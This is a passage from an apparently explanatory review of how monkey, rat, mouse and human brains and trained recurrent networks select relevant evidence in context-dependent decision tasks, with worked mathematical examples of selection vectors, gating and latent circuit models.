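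These are still averages over many trials, and because most of the units were recorded in separate sessions, nobody can reconstruct the population's path on a single trial. The recordings and analysis code are available on the University of Zurich's *Code and Data* page for anyone who wants to repeat the analysis.

### Four properties of the population activity

While the dots were on the screen, activity moved gradually along the choice axis, in opposite directions depending on which target the monkey went on to choose. It stayed displaced after the dots disappeared, as expected if it stored the accumulated evidence. The same choice axis described this movement in both contexts.

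The path was curved, however. Activity left the choice axis in an arc and returned to it by about the time the dots went off. Stronger motion extended the arc further along the motion axis, and the direction of motion determined which way it bent. Colour had the same effect along the colour axis. Mante and colleagues interpret these arcs as momentary evidence, the evidence arriving at that instant rather than the running total. When the monkey chose wrongly at the lowest coherence, the momentary evidence pointed towards the target it chose, though more weakly than on correct trials. We would expect this if noise in the evidence caused some of the errors.

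The context hardly changed the axes. Separate regressions for the two contexts gave largely overlapping sets of directions. Motion also pushed activity about as far along the motion axis when the monkey was judging colour as when it was judging motion.

Context did change the location of the activity in state space, separating the trajectories for the motion and colour contexts along the context axis.

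### The three rejected models

Any account of the task has to explain why motion moves the activity along the choice axis in the motion context but not in the colour context. Mante and colleagues considered three models in which this difference depends on the overlap between the motion input and the choice axis. The overlap is the dot product of the two directions, written as vectors in a plane. The arrows in the table go from the motion context to the colour context.

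| Account | Motion input | Choice axis | Overlap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early selection | (1, 0) → (0, 0) | (1, 0) → (1, 0) | 1 → 0 |
| Context-dependent input direction | (1, 0) → (0, 1) | (1, 0) → (1, 0) | 1 → 0 |
| Context-dependent choice axis | (0, 1) → (0, 1) | (0, 1) → (1, 0) | 1 → 0 |
| Recordings, idealised | (0, 1) → (0, 1) | (1, 0) → (1, 0) | 0 → 0 |

Early selection predicts straight trajectories, because the relevant input pushes activity directly along the choice axis and the irrelevant input never arrives. The recorded trajectories were curved, and the irrelevant signals were too large for early selection to explain. They were somewhat weaker than the relevant ones, but in one of the two monkeys (monkey A), irrelevant motion at the highest coherence moved activity further along the motion axis than relevant motion at the middle coherence did. The irrelevant motion still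 had almost no effect on choices, while the weaker relevant motion had a large one, so signal size alone cannot explain how much the motion influenced choices.

The other two models let the irrelevant input into the prefrontal cortex but rotate either the input direction or the choice axis between contexts, so that the two align only when the input is relevant. Either rotation would produce strong interactions between context and the other variables in single neurons. The recordings gave little support for such a rotation, since the same axes described the activity in both contexts.

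To see what their analysis would have found under each of these models, Mante and colleagues simulated a population of neurons for each and ran the same regressions. The units' choice coefficients in the two contexts had a correlation of −0.01 when the simulated choice axis turned with context, and 0.93 in the other simulations. So the method would have detected a choice axis that turned this much.

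Mante and colleagues concluded from monkey A's data that no model can be right if the overlap between the momentary evidence and the choice axis determines how much the evidence affects behaviour. Their rejection of the idea that context changes the inputs is now in doubt, because Soldado-Magraner and colleagues found that a model in which context subtly changes the inputs fitted the recordings as well as one in which it changes the recurrent dynamics.

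Early selection might also affect activity in sensory areas. Mante and colleagues recorded from monkey A's middle temporal area, which processes visual motion, and found no consistent change in firing rates between contexts. They did not publish those recordings, but they cite two studies of similar tasks that found the same result.

### Colour in monkey F

Monkey F's motion signals behaved like monkey A's, but its colour signals did not. Across monkey F's units, the colour and choice coefficients had a correlation of 0.85. If we treat this correlation as the cosine of an angle, the colour and choice vectors were about 32 degrees apart. In monkey A, no two of the four variables had coefficients with a correlation above 0.26, so their vectors were at least about 75 degrees apart.

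Early selection predicts this resemblance between colour and choice. But monkey F's activity also moved slightly along the colour axis in both contexts, which early selection does not predict. Mante and colleagues wrote that they could neither accept nor reject early selection for colour in this animal, so their claim covers motion in both monkeys but colour in only one. Two animals are too few to show whether monkey F's colour signals were unusual or common.

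### Two line attractors in one network

Mante and colleagues looked in their trained network for a mechanism, other than overlap with the choice axis, that could determine which evidence counts. They tested the network on 14,400 simulated trials, 200 for each of the 72 conditions. Its choices followed the relevant signal, and the irrelevant signal had no effect on them.

The network's trajectories had the four properties found in the monkeys. Some of this agreement was built in. The connections that carry motion and colour into the network are the same in both contexts, so the input directions could not change much. But the training did not specify how the network should stop an irrelevant input from affecting its answer.

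The team found many fixed points in each context. They form an approximate line attractor along the choice axis, with a stable attractor at each end, one for each choice. The lines for the motion and colour contexts are separated along the context axis and never exist together, because the cue that creates one removes the other.

They then set the network's state on one of these points, applied a motion or colour pulse lasting one millisecond, and watched the state settle. Every pulse immediately moved the state some way along the line. A motion pulse moved it about equally far in both contexts, so the initial movement did not predict the final one. As the state then relaxed back to the line, it moved further in the same direction if the pulse was relevant, and returned to where it had started if the pulse was irrelevant.

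During the relaxation, the state always moved at right angles to a direction called the selection vector. In the motion context, this vector pointed largely along the motion input and at right angles to the colour input. In the colour context, it was the other way round. Zhang, Feng and Min (2025), in *Elucidating the selection mechanisms in context-dependent computation through low-rank neural network modeling*, call this selection vector modulation, because the selection vector changes between contexts while the input vector stays the same.

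*Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems* (2021) approximates a network trained on this task differently, using a set of linear systems and switching between them as the network's state moves. It again finds one line of points for each context and selection vectors approximately perpendicular to the irrelevant input.

### A worked example of selection

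A two-dimensional system can do the same thing. Let the choice axis be $(1,0)$. In both contexts, a motion pulse moves the state by $(0.5, 1)$ and a colour pulse moves it by $(0.5, -1)$. Both pulses favour choice 1, and both initially move the state 0.5 along the choice axis.

Let the selection vector be $(1, 0.5)$ in the motion context and $(1, -0.5)$ in the colour context. The dot product of the selection vector with the pulse gives the final position on the line:

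| Context | Selection vector | Motion pulse (0.5, 1) | Colour pulse (0.5, −1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Motion | (1, 0.5) | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 |
| Colour | (1, −0.5) | 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 |

Each pulse ends at 1 if it is relevant and at 0 if it is irrelevant. To see how this happens over time, write $x$ for the position along the choice axis and $y$ for the distance from it. The dynamics are

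$$\frac{d}{dt}\begin{pmatrix} x \\ y \end{pmatrix} = L \begin{pmatrix} 0 & k \\ 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} x \\ y \end{pmatrix},$$

where $L$ sets the speed, and $k$ is 0.5 in the motion context and −0.5 in the colour context. The left column is zero, so a state on the choice axis stays where it is. The bottom row makes $y$ decay. The entry $k$ makes $y$ push $x$ forwards or backwards while it decays. Multiplying the matrix from the left by $(1, k)$ gives zero, which confirms that $(1,k)$ is the selection vector.

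After a pulse that puts the state at $(x_0, y_0)$, the solution is

$$x(t) = x_0 + k\,y_0\,(1 - e^{-Lt}), \qquad y(t) = y_0\,e^{-Lt}.$$

For a motion pulse, the position along the choice axis is then:

| Time after the pulse | 0 | $1/L$ | $2/L$ | $4/L$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Motion context | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Colour context | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.01 |

At the moment of the pulse there is no difference between the contexts. The difference develops as the state returns to the line.

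The example also covers evidence that arrives continuously. Suppose that motion arrives at a steady strength $m$ and moves the state by $m(0.5, 1)$ per unit of time. The distance from the line settles at $y = m/L$, where decay balances the input. The position along the line then changes at the rate $0.5m + km$, which is $m$ in the motion context and zero in the colour context. So steady irrelevant motion keeps the activity displaced from the line without adding to the total, which explains how irrelevant evidence can be clearly visible in a population's activity even though it isn't integrated. This behaviour also matches the 2013 network, whose trajectories ran parallel to the line at a distance proportional to the average strength of the evidence and relaxed back to the line when the input stopped.

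In a trained network, the cue can change $k$ through the slopes of the units' response curves. Suppose a pulse displaces two units equally. One excites the units that carry the choice, and the other inhibits them through equally strong connections. If the cue gives the exciting unit a slope of 0.75 and the inhibiting unit a slope of 0.25, the net effect on the choice units is $k = 0.75 - 0.25 = 0.5$. If the cue swaps the slopes, $k$ is −0.5.

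In the plane, motion and colour share one off-axis direction, but a third dimension lets each have its own. The motion pulse becomes $(0.5, 1, 0)$ and the colour pulse $(0.5, 0, 1)$, and the selection vector is $(1, 0.5, -0.5)$ in the motion context and $(1, -0.5, 0.5)$ in the colour context. Ten signals would need ten off-axis directions and a selection vector with eleven entries, where the first is 1, the relevant signal's entry is 0.5 and the other nine are −0.5. This is a simple way to see why Mante and colleagues expected the mechanism to extend to many inputs. But each irrelevant signal stays out of the total only if its on-axis and off-axis contributions cancel. If one entry were −0.4 instead of −0.5, a tenth of that signal would leak into the total.

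### Non-normal dynamics

The matrix in the example is non-normal, meaning that its eigenvectors are not all perpendicular. One right eigenvector is the choice axis $(1,0)$, with eigenvalue zero. The other is $(-k, 1)$, with eigenvalue $-L$, and the state returns to the choice axis along this direction, at an angle of about 63 degrees. After a motion pulse, this slanted return moves the state forwards along the choice axis in the motion context and back in the colour context.

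If $k$ were zero, the eigenvectors would be perpendicular and the matrix would be normal. After any pulse, the state would drop straight back to the choice axis, and its final position would equal the initial movement of 0.5. Motion and colour would count equally in both contexts. In this example, selection therefore requires non-normal dynamics.

Under normal dynamics, an input counts for as much as it overlaps with the line attractor, but this need not hold under non-normal dynamics. Pagan and colleagues show this by applying the same pulse, $(1, 0.8)$, to three linear systems whose line attractors point in different directions. The pulse at first moves the state 1.27 along the line in one system, 1.00 in another and 0.14 in the third, yet in all three the state ends 0.2 along the line. The selection vector cannot be perpendicular to the line attractor, but the two directions are otherwise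 independent.

Pagan and colleagues also argue that we should expect non-normal dynamics in any network, biological or artificial, because exactly symmetric connections are so unlikely. The 2013 network therefore needed no special feature to select evidence in this way.

H. S. Seung had already described line attractors and their left eigenvectors in 1996, in work on how the brain keeps the eyes still. Mante and colleagues found that one network can change the direction of its selection vector when a cue changes. They also found that, within a context, the selection vector points in nearly the same direction at every fixed point along the line. A network needs this to integrate well, because if the selection vector turned as the total grew, the same evidence would count for more or less depending on what came before it, and irrelevant evidence could begin to affect the total late in the trial.

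Their analysis linearised the network in terms of its activations, and Pagan and colleagues point out that this choice guarantees that the input vector is the same in both contexts.

### Differences between the network and the monkeys

The selection vector was computed only for the trained network. Computing it requires knowing the connections between units, which nobody has measured in the monkeys, and the regression finds only the directions in which activity varies with each signal. The argument that monkeys use a selection vector is therefore based on the rejection of the other models and on the resemblance between the monkeys' neural trajectories and the network's.

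The clearest difference between the network and the monkeys is in how their activity responds to the momentary evidence. In the network, as in the example above, activity stays away from the line attractor for as long as the input lasts, whereas in the monkeys it curved back to the choice axis before the dots disappeared. Mante and colleagues suggest that the brain weakens the sensory inputs to the prefrontal cortex once the monkey has reached a decision. This is plausible, but their network has no mechanism for it.

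Aoi, Mante and Pillow (2020), in *Prefrontal cortex exhibits multi-dimensional dynamic encoding during decision-making*, report a different time course, in which evidence first accumulates linearly and the activity then rotates through state space. A network whose state only moves along a line and relaxes back to it would not show this rotation. They did confirm that the prefrontal cortex carries both relevant and irrelevant sensory information.

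Irrelevant evidence had no effect on the network's choices but weakly affected the monkeys'. This weak effect could arise if the selection vector were not quite perpendicular to the irrelevant input, but many other imperfections could also cause it.

Finally, the monkeys' trajectories tended to drift towards choice 1 whatever the evidence, strongly in monkey F and weakly in monkey A. The target for choice 1 was in the part of the visual field that the recorded neurons responded to, so the drift means that their firing rates tended to rise during the trial. Mante and colleagues interpret it as urgency, a signal that grows with time and ensures that the animal decides before the dots vanish. They subtracted this drift from monkey F's trajectories before comparing them with the models.

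To test whether their account still held with urgency, they trained another network to reproduce the running total of an integrator with an urgency signal throughout the trial. In each context, this network had a single stable fixed point, at the decision boundary, and a curve of slow points along which activity drifted towards it. The drift was too strong for the curve to count as a line attractor. The network still selected evidence in the same way, by rotating the left eigenvector of the slow direction. The network they trained without noise also used this mechanism.

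## The view that irrelevant evidence is filtered out early

*Researchers Discover How Neural Circuits Zero in on the Specific Information* (Neuroscience News, 2013) reports that William Newsome, the senior researcher on the 2013 study, and Valerio Mante expected early selection, in which the irrelevant signal drops out long before it reaches the neurons that make the decision. Their recordings from monkeys counted against this, at least for motion, but later recordings from rats support it.

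### The case for an early filter

Attention experiments had given researchers good reason to expect a filter, because sensory neurons often respond differently depending on what the animal is doing. *Contextual gating of whisker-evoked responses by frontal cortex supports flexible decision making* (Ghaderi, Crochet and Petersen, 2026) reviews early recordings from the primary visual cortex of macaques, the first cortical area to process images. Some neurons there fired at different rates to the same image depending on which of two judgements about line position the monkey was making. In *Decoding of Visual Attention from LFP Signals of Macaque MT* (2014), a monkey attended to one of two patterns of moving dots, and researchers decoded its attention from electrical signals in its middle temporal area (MT).

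That monkey's two patterns were in different places, so its brain could favour the neurons that respond to one place over those that respond to the other. In the context-dependent task, motion and colour come from the same dots, so a filter would have to weaken one feature and spare the other at the same location. Most attention experiments don't require such specific filtering.

The other argument for an early filter is that it simplifies integration. If only relevant evidence arrives, the integrating area can add up whatever it receives, using the same connections in every context, and it can serve many tasks. The filter also keeps out noise. In the earlier example, with a relevant coherence of 0.1, noise of 1 and 75 steps, perfect selection gives 81% correct. If the irrelevant signal has a coherence of zero but its fluctuations enter the sum at full strength, the noise grows by a factor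 of $\sqrt 2$ and accuracy falls to about 73%. A selection vector at right angles to the irrelevant input would remove this noise too, so we can't tell from good performance which mechanism an animal uses.

### Absent, weaker or without effect

Researchers use phrases like "filtered out" for three different findings. Suppose that activity in a sensory area has two coordinates and that the next area reads only the second. A relevant signal produces the activity $(1,1)$, so the next area receives 1. An irrelevant signal of the same strength could behave in any of these ways:

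| The irrelevant signal is | Activity in the sensory area | Received by the next area |
| --- | --- | --- |
| absent | (0, 0) | 0 |
| weaker | (0.2, 0.2) | 0.2 |
| in a direction that has no effect | (1, 0) | 0 |

If early filtering weakens the irrelevant signal to a fifth of its strength, the remainder impairs decisions more than the leak of a tenth described earlier. An irrelevant coherence of 0.5 would then cancel a relevant coherence of 0.1 that points the other way, and the subject would be guessing. If the irrelevant signal is only weakened, then either the weakening has to be severe or a later stage has to remove the rest.

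A weak signal is hard to distinguish from an absent one in recordings. Suppose each neuron's average responses to two stimuli differ by $d$ standard deviations, and that the neurons' noise is independent. The best decoder of $n$ such neurons is right with probability $\Phi(d\sqrt n/2)$. If $d$ is 0.1, the decoder is right 57% of the time with 13 neurons, which could easily look like chance in a small experiment, and 72% of the time with 130.

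Each finding also applies to a particular area. In the last row of the table, the irrelevant signal is at full strength in the sensory area and absent from the next one. Early selection only requires the irrelevant signal to be filtered out before it reaches the area that integrates evidence, so strong irrelevant signals in a sensory area don't refute it.

### Population gating in the auditory cortex of rats

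The best evidence for early selection has this form. In *Early selection of task-relevant features through population gating*, Barbosa, Proville and colleagues (2023) reanalysed recordings from six rats that had learned to judge either the location or the pitch of a sound. Each sound lasted 250 milliseconds and combined a burst of noise from the left or right speaker with a high or low warble from both speakers. In location blocks, the rat earned water by going to the left port if the noise came from the left, and had to stay in the centre port if it came from the right. In pitch blocks, it had to go to the right port for a low warble and stay in the centre port for a high one. Each block had 20 trials with only the relevant feature, then 60 with both.

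The recordings covered 130 neurons in the primary auditory cortex (A1) and 131 in the prelimbic region of the medial prefrontal cortex. Because few of these neurons had been recorded together, Barbosa and colleagues combined trials from different sessions and animals into artificial populations. They then trained decoders to make distinctions such as left versus right, and tested each decoder in both contexts.

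A1 carried both features whether or not they were relevant. A decoder trained on location when location was irrelevant worked well in both contexts, but a decoder trained when location was relevant did much worse on trials where location was irrelevant. To see why, suppose left and right produce $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$ when location is irrelevant, and $(1,3)$ and $(-1,0)$ when it is relevant. The decoder trained when location was irrelevant uses only the first coordinate, along which left and right are always 2 apart. The other decoder uses the direction $(2,3)$, along which they are 3.6 apart when location is relevant and only 1.1 apart when it isn't.

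Barbosa and colleagues call the first direction the sensory axis and the second the selection axis. Activity along the selection axis grows when a sound is relevant. The extra activity came mainly from the "go" stimulus, which called for a movement. The selection axis is different from the selection vector of the 2013 network, which determines how far an input finally moves the state.

The decoders could read the relevant feature from the prefrontal cortex but not the irrelevant one. With 131 neurons and independent noise, even a difference of 0.1 standard deviations per neuron would give an ideal decoder about 72% accuracy, so any irrelevant signal was probably very small. The irrelevant sound was therefore present in A1 but had no effect there, and was nearly absent from the prefrontal cortex.

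### How the gating works

To find a mechanism, Barbosa and colleagues trained a low-rank network, an RNN whose connection matrix is the sum of a few simple patterns. One pattern was enough, which made the connection from unit $j$ to unit $i$ proportional to $m_i n_j$. Recurrent activity in such a network can only move along the direction $m$, and the vector $n$ determines which inputs drive it. The inputs for the two sounds and the output weights were random and fixed, while training changed $m$, $n$ and the context inputs.

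They then sorted the units into groups with similar connections and replaced every unit's connections with random ones that had the same statistics as its group's. The network still worked with three groups but not with fewer. Group A passes sound A to the output direction, and group B passes sound B. The third group has negative feedback, which holds the output near zero when the correct response is to stay put.

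The context input opens one gate and closes the other by changing the units' gain, the slope of their response curves. For the hyperbolic tangent, the slope is 1 at an activation of 0 and about 0.07 at an activation of 2. If context A leaves group A near 0 and pushes group B to 2, the output direction receives

$$1 \times A + 0.07 \times B,$$

and context B reverses the two numbers. Sound B still changes the activity of many units in context A, but hardly any of that change reaches the output.

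The resemblance to A1 is partly built in, because fixed input connections guarantee that the sensory axis stays the same. But the mechanism also leads to a prediction that was not built in. Each group should have a lower resting rate in the context in which it passes on its sound, because a unit pushed onto the flat part of its curve fires more before the sound arrives.

In A1, 48 neurons fired less before the sound in location blocks (the location group), 36 fired less in pitch blocks (the pitch group), and 46 showed no significant difference. As predicted, the location group separated "go" from "no-go" sounds along the output direction only in location blocks, and the pitch group did so only in pitch blocks. This context dependence was stronger than in randomly relabelled neurons for both groups ($p = 0.03$ for location and $p = 0.004$ for pitch) but not for the remaining neurons. This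 is good evidence because the researchers sorted the neurons by their activity before the sound and tested them on their activity during it. However, the pitch group did not differ significantly from the unsorted neurons when compared directly, and there was no reliable gating in prefrontal neurons sorted the same way.

### A model with two areas

The trained network receives the context as an external input, so it does not explain where the control signal comes from. Barbosa and colleagues therefore built a second network by hand, with one part for A1 and one for the prefrontal cortex. Only the A1 part receives sounds. The prefrontal part receives a brief context cue, stores it in persistent activity and sends it back to A1, where it sets the gain of the groups. A1 sends activity along its output direction to the prefrontal part, which gives the answer. Neither part can solve the task alone.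 As in the rats, the relevant sound appears in A1 before it appears in the prefrontal cortex.

The connections between the two parts never change, but trial-to-trial fluctuations in the two parts are correlated along different directions in each context because different groups of A1 units are active in the exchange between the parts. Testing this prediction requires recording from both areas at once, and each rat had electrodes in only one. The context signal could also reach A1 through a third area, such as the thalamus.

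The model makes the economy argument concrete, since one prefrontal circuit could hold the rule for several tasks and control a different sensory area in each. But the rats' task differs from the monkeys' in ways that might favour an early filter. The sounds were short and each feature had only two values, so the rats had little need to accumulate evidence, and nobody has shown that the prelimbic region would accumulate it. Relevant sounds were also closely tied to moving or staying put, so the task itself does not separate sound from choice. Barbosa and colleagues used error trials to separate the two and found that both areas still carried information about the relevant sound.

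### Trees and brain scans

In humans, brain imaging also suggests that frontal areas carry mainly the relevant feature. Flesch and colleagues asked 32 people to decide whether to plant trees that varied in five steps of leaf density and five of branch density. A blue or orange frame showed which of two gardens the tree was for. Participants had to learn from rewards and penalties that leaf density determined whether a tree grew in one garden and branch density determined it in the other. They practised one garden at a time for 900 trials, then judged 600 trees in mixed order in the scanner, without feedback. Accuracy rose from 64% before the main training to 88% in the scanner.

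The analysis measured how much the brain's activity patterns differed between every pair of trees. If a brain area keeps both features in both gardens, its patterns for two trees that differ only in leaf density should differ equally in each garden. If it keeps only the relevant feature, those patterns should differ in the leaf garden and be the same in the branch garden.

Activity in early visual cortex followed branch density in both gardens, and a decoder trained on a feature when it was relevant also worked when that feature was irrelevant. Three regions in the frontal and parietal lobes fitted the second pattern best. People whose regions fitted this pattern better also tended to be less influenced by the irrelevant feature in their choices, with a rank correlation of 0.38 in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex.

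The irrelevant feature was weaker in these regions but may still have been present. In the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, the test for decoding it gave $p = 0.0275$, which would pass the usual threshold of 0.05 but not the threshold of 0.0125 that Flesch and colleagues used to correct for multiple comparisons. Timing is a larger problem because the scanner took one image every two seconds and each tree was on the screen for 1.5 seconds. Researchers can't tell from the images whether the irrelevant feature never arrived or arrived and then faded, as it did in the same researchers' reanalysis of one of the 2013 monkeys.

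### Rich and lazy learning

Flesch and colleagues also asked when a network would learn to filter. They trained networks without recurrent connections on a simplified task, in which a blob's position replaced the tree. Each network had 25 inputs for the image, two for the context, 100 hidden units that output zero when their input is negative, and one output.

How the network handled the irrelevant feature depended on the size of its random starting connections. When these were large, the hidden units hardly changed during training and kept both features in both contexts, while the output connections learned to pick out the right answer. Researchers call this lazy learning. When the starting connections were small, the hidden units reorganised and compressed the irrelevant feature, which is called rich learning.

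Lazy networks learned up to ten times faster, but rich networks tolerated noise better. When the researchers kept only the main directions of the hidden activity, rich networks needed three to maintain their best performance and lazy networks needed eight.

Rich networks filter in much the same way as the two-unit solution described earlier. A hidden unit gets a positive connection from one context input and a negative one from the other, so it is active in only one context, and it receives mainly the feature that matters in that context. Up to about 60% of the hidden units responded in only one context. Removing them cut accuracy to about 70%, while removing the units that were insensitive to context did not reduce accuracy.

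Activity in human frontal and parietal cortex resembles that of rich networks, while activity in early visual cortex resembles that of lazy ones. This is evidence about how trained brains represent the two features, but a network with a single hidden layer can't show at which stage a brain filters out the irrelevant one. A deeper network trained on the tree images is more informative. After rich learning, its early layer kept both features and its middle layers compressed the irrelevant one, roughly matching the change from visual to frontal areas in the human scans.

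### Sensory areas that don't filter

Area MT is the obvious place to look for an early filter on motion, but several studies have found none there. The weakest evidence is Mante and colleagues' unpublished recordings from one monkey. *A Leaky-Integrator Model as a Control Mechanism Underlying Flexible Decision Making* (Mitani, Sasaki and colleagues, 2013) describes and models more detailed evidence from earlier experiments by Ryo Sasaki and Takanori Uka. Two monkeys judged either the direction or the depth of moving dots, depending on the colour of the fixation point. Most MT neurons respond to both features, and their sensitivity to each was the same in the two tasks.

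The task did change the relation between the neurons and the monkeys' choices. Some neurons preferred a direction and a depth that called for opposite eye movements. When such a neuron's activity was correlated with the monkey's choices in one task, it was almost uncorrelated with them in the other. Sasaki and Uka concluded that the brain reads out different MT neurons for each task.

This conclusion leaves room for early selection, because a gate could block irrelevant evidence between MT and the integrating area. *A dendritic disinhibitory circuit mechanism for pathway-specific gating* (2016) describes a model with such a gate. Motion and colour inputs converge on the same neurons, and the context controls inhibitory cells that act on those neurons' dendrites, the branches where the inputs arrive, so that only the relevant input reaches the decision circuit. The model can fit a monkey's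 choices in the context-dependent task, but so can models that select later. The irrelevant motion signals in both monkeys' prefrontal cortex are also hard to reconcile with a gate that closes completely.

Mitani and colleagues compared a gate with an alternative in which the irrelevant evidence reaches an integrator of its own and leaks away. For a steady leak at rate $k$, the total at time $T$ is

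$$I(T) = \int_0^T e^{-k(T-t)}\, i(t)\, dt,$$

where $i(t)$ is the irrelevant evidence at time $t$. For a stimulus of fixed length, this is the same as a perfect integrator behind a gate that starts almost closed and opens as the trial goes on. With a leak time of 100 milliseconds, about a fifth of steady irrelevant evidence would survive a 500-millisecond trial.

Simulations that varied the timing distinguished a gate from a leaky integrator. If the brain settles on the task late, a leaky integrator can still discard irrelevant evidence it has already stored, but a gate can't, so Mitani and colleagues preferred the leaky integrator. The monkeys' choices still depended somewhat on the irrelevant feature, with a score of 0.70 on a scale from 0 (no switching) to 1 (perfect switching).

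Other visual recordings suggest the same. *Weak evidence for neural correlates of task-switching in macaque V1* (2023) reports on two monkeys that switched between two judgements of orientation while viewing nearly identical images. In *Sensory and Choice Responses in MT Distinct from Motion Encoding* (2023), changing which part of a motion stimulus monkeys relied on produced large changes in MT responses, but these changes did not directly affect how well the monkeys judged motion.

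None of this rules out a small effect. Soldado-Magraner and colleagues fitted a model with subtle input changes to the 2013 recordings, and it limits how large the attention effects in sensory areas would have to be. A study looking for a consistent rise or fall in firing rates could miss changes of that size.

### Later stages of hearing and touch

Auditory cortex seems to change with the task more than MT does, and the change becomes more specific after A1. Bagur, Averseng and colleagues (2018), in *Go/No-Go task engagement enhances population representation of target stimuli*, recorded from 370 units in A1 of two ferrets. When the animals performed a task instead of only listening, A1 carried less precise information about the timing of clicks, and the target sound moved A1 activity much further from its resting state than the other sound did.

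Heller, Hamersky and David (2024), in *Task-specific invariant representation in auditory cortex*, had four ferrets detect a tone hidden in noise. Performing the task made all sounds easier to tell apart from activity in A1. In the next auditory area, the improvement was largest for the distinction between tone and no tone, and the ferrets performed better in sessions where this improvement was larger. Both studies compare performing a task with passive listening, so neither tests whether the brain filters out one feature when the rule switches to another.

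Ghaderi and colleagues did vary the rule from trial to trial, in mice. One tone meant that the mouse should lick for water if something moved its whisker a second later, and another tone meant that it should not. The mice licked on 78% of the first kind of trial and 13% of the second. The team recorded 10,294 units in five cortical areas. From the activity of 50 neurons just before the whisker moved, they could decode the rule with these accuracies:

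| Area | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Primary auditory cortex | 52% |
| Primary whisker cortex | 52% |
| Secondary whisker cortex | 52% |
| Whisker motor cortex | 64% |
| Anterolateral motor cortex | 61% |

The whisker response in sensory cortex was briefly smaller when the whisker movement called for a lick, whereas an early filter should have made it larger. A lasting effect of the rule on the whisker response first appeared in the whisker motor cortex, a frontal area, 20 milliseconds after the whisker moved. Silencing that area between the tone and the whisker movement reduced licking by 45%. The mice therefore seem to apply the rule in frontal cortex, after the touch signal has arrived. However, they had only one stimulus to accept or ignore, and choosing between two features of the same stimulus may require a filter that this task does not.

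## The view that a small circuit inhibits the irrelevant evidence

If irrelevant evidence reaches the frontal cortex, neurons that respond to the cue could still inhibit the neurons that carry it. Modellers proposed circuits of this kind decades before anyone trained a recurrent network on the context-dependent task. Langdon and Engel (2025), in *Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks*, argue that trained networks use the same mechanism and that the mixed responses of single units hide it. Their method fits a small circuit to the activity of a large network.

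### Circuits that modellers wired by hand

The older models contain a few groups of neurons, each representing one task variable. Langdon and Engel cite a 1989 model of the prefrontal cortex by Dehaene and Changeux and a 1990 model of the Stroop task by Cohen, Dunbar and McClelland, among others. In the Stroop task, people name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour, so they have to ignore the word's meaning. The gating model in *A dendritic disinhibitory circuit mechanism for pathway-specific gating* is related to these models. Irrelevant colour affects its choices most when the motion is weak.

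A simple inhibitory circuit for the context-dependent task needs eight groups, or nodes:

| Node | Connections |
| --- | --- |
| Motion context | inhibits red and green |
| Colour context | inhibits left motion and right motion |
| Right motion, red | excite right choice |
| Left motion, green | excite left choice |

Suppose that motion with coherence $m$ gives the right-motion node an input of $(1+m)/2$ and the left-motion node an input of $(1-m)/2$. Colour drives the red and green nodes in the same way. A sensory node's activity is its input minus the inhibition it receives, or zero if that is negative. In the motion context, let motion weakly favour the right choice (coherence 0.04) and colour favour the left choice (coherence −0.2). The red node then has an input of 0.4 and the green node an input of 0.6.

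| Inhibition of the colour nodes | Red | Green | Net evidence for right | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | right |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.06 | left |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.16 | left |

Inhibition of 0.3 doesn't help, because it lowers red and green by the same amount and colour still favours the left choice by 0.2. Inhibition works only if it pushes the nodes to zero, where they stop responding to their inputs. This threshold provides the nonlinearity that any solution to the task needs.

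### Fitting a small circuit to a large network

A trained network has no labelled nodes, and most of its units respond to several variables. The latent circuit model assumes that a few hidden nodes produce this activity. If $y$ is the activity of the network's $N$ units and $x$ is the activity of $n$ nodes, then

$$y = Qx,$$

where $Q$ has one column for each node. The columns all have length one and are perpendicular to one another. For example, suppose that three units mix two nodes, with columns $q_1 = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$ and $q_2 = (0.8, -0.6, 0)$. If the nodes have activities of 1 and 0.5, the units have activities of 1, 0.5 and 0. Both active units depend on both nodes, but multiplying the units' activity by the transposed matrix $Q^T$ recovers the activity of each node.

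The nodes form a recurrent network of their own:

$$\dot x = -x + f(w_{\text{rec}}\,x + w_{\text{in}}\,u), \qquad z = w_{\text{out}}\,x.$$

Here $u$ is the task input, $z$ is the output, and $f$ replaces negative numbers with zero. The matrices $w_{\text{rec}}$, $w_{\text{in}}$ and $w_{\text{out}}$ contain the recurrent, input and output connections. A program looks for the $Q$ and the connections that minimise

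$$L = \sum_{k,t} \lVert y_{tk} - Qx_{tk}\rVert + \lVert z_{tk} - w_{\text{out}}\,x_{tk}\rVert,$$

summed over trials $k$ and time steps $t$. The first term measures how badly the circuit reproduces the units' activity, and the second measures how badly it reproduces the task output. The program simulates the circuit on each trial and adjusts all these numbers by gradient descent. Many runs end in poor solutions, so Langdon and Engel fit 100 circuits from different random starting values and keep the ten that best predict held-out data.

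Targeted dimensionality reduction also estimates a direction for each task variable, but it doesn't model how one variable affects another. In the latent circuit, context nodes can affect sensory nodes, which can affect choice nodes. The circuit has to generate the whole time course of the activity from the task inputs.

### How the two sets of connections relate

The fitting procedure uses the large network's activity and output but not its connections. If the fit is good, however, the small circuit's connections should also be present in the large network. Langdon and Engel derive the relation for a network that follows

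$$\dot y = -y + f(W_{\text{rec}}\,y + W_{\text{in}}\,u).$$

If $y = Qx$ at all times, then $\dot y = Q\dot x$. Multiplying by $Q^T$ gives $Q^T\dot y = \dot x$, because $Q^TQ$ is the identity matrix. Substituting the two network equations and cancelling the decay terms leaves

$$Q^T f(W_{\text{rec}}\,Qx + W_{\text{in}}\,u) = f(w_{\text{rec}}\,x + w_{\text{in}}\,u).$$

Where every unit and node receives a positive total input, $f$ changes nothing and both sides are linear in $x$ and $u$. If they agree throughout some region of states and inputs, their coefficients must match:

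$$Q^T W_{\text{rec}}\,Q = w_{\text{rec}}, \qquad Q^T W_{\text{in}} = w_{\text{in}}.$$

The connection from node $j$ to node $i$ therefore measures how strongly activity in pattern $q_j$ drives activity in pattern $q_i$ through all the connections of the large network. The large network can have many other connections, so its matrix need not have low rank.

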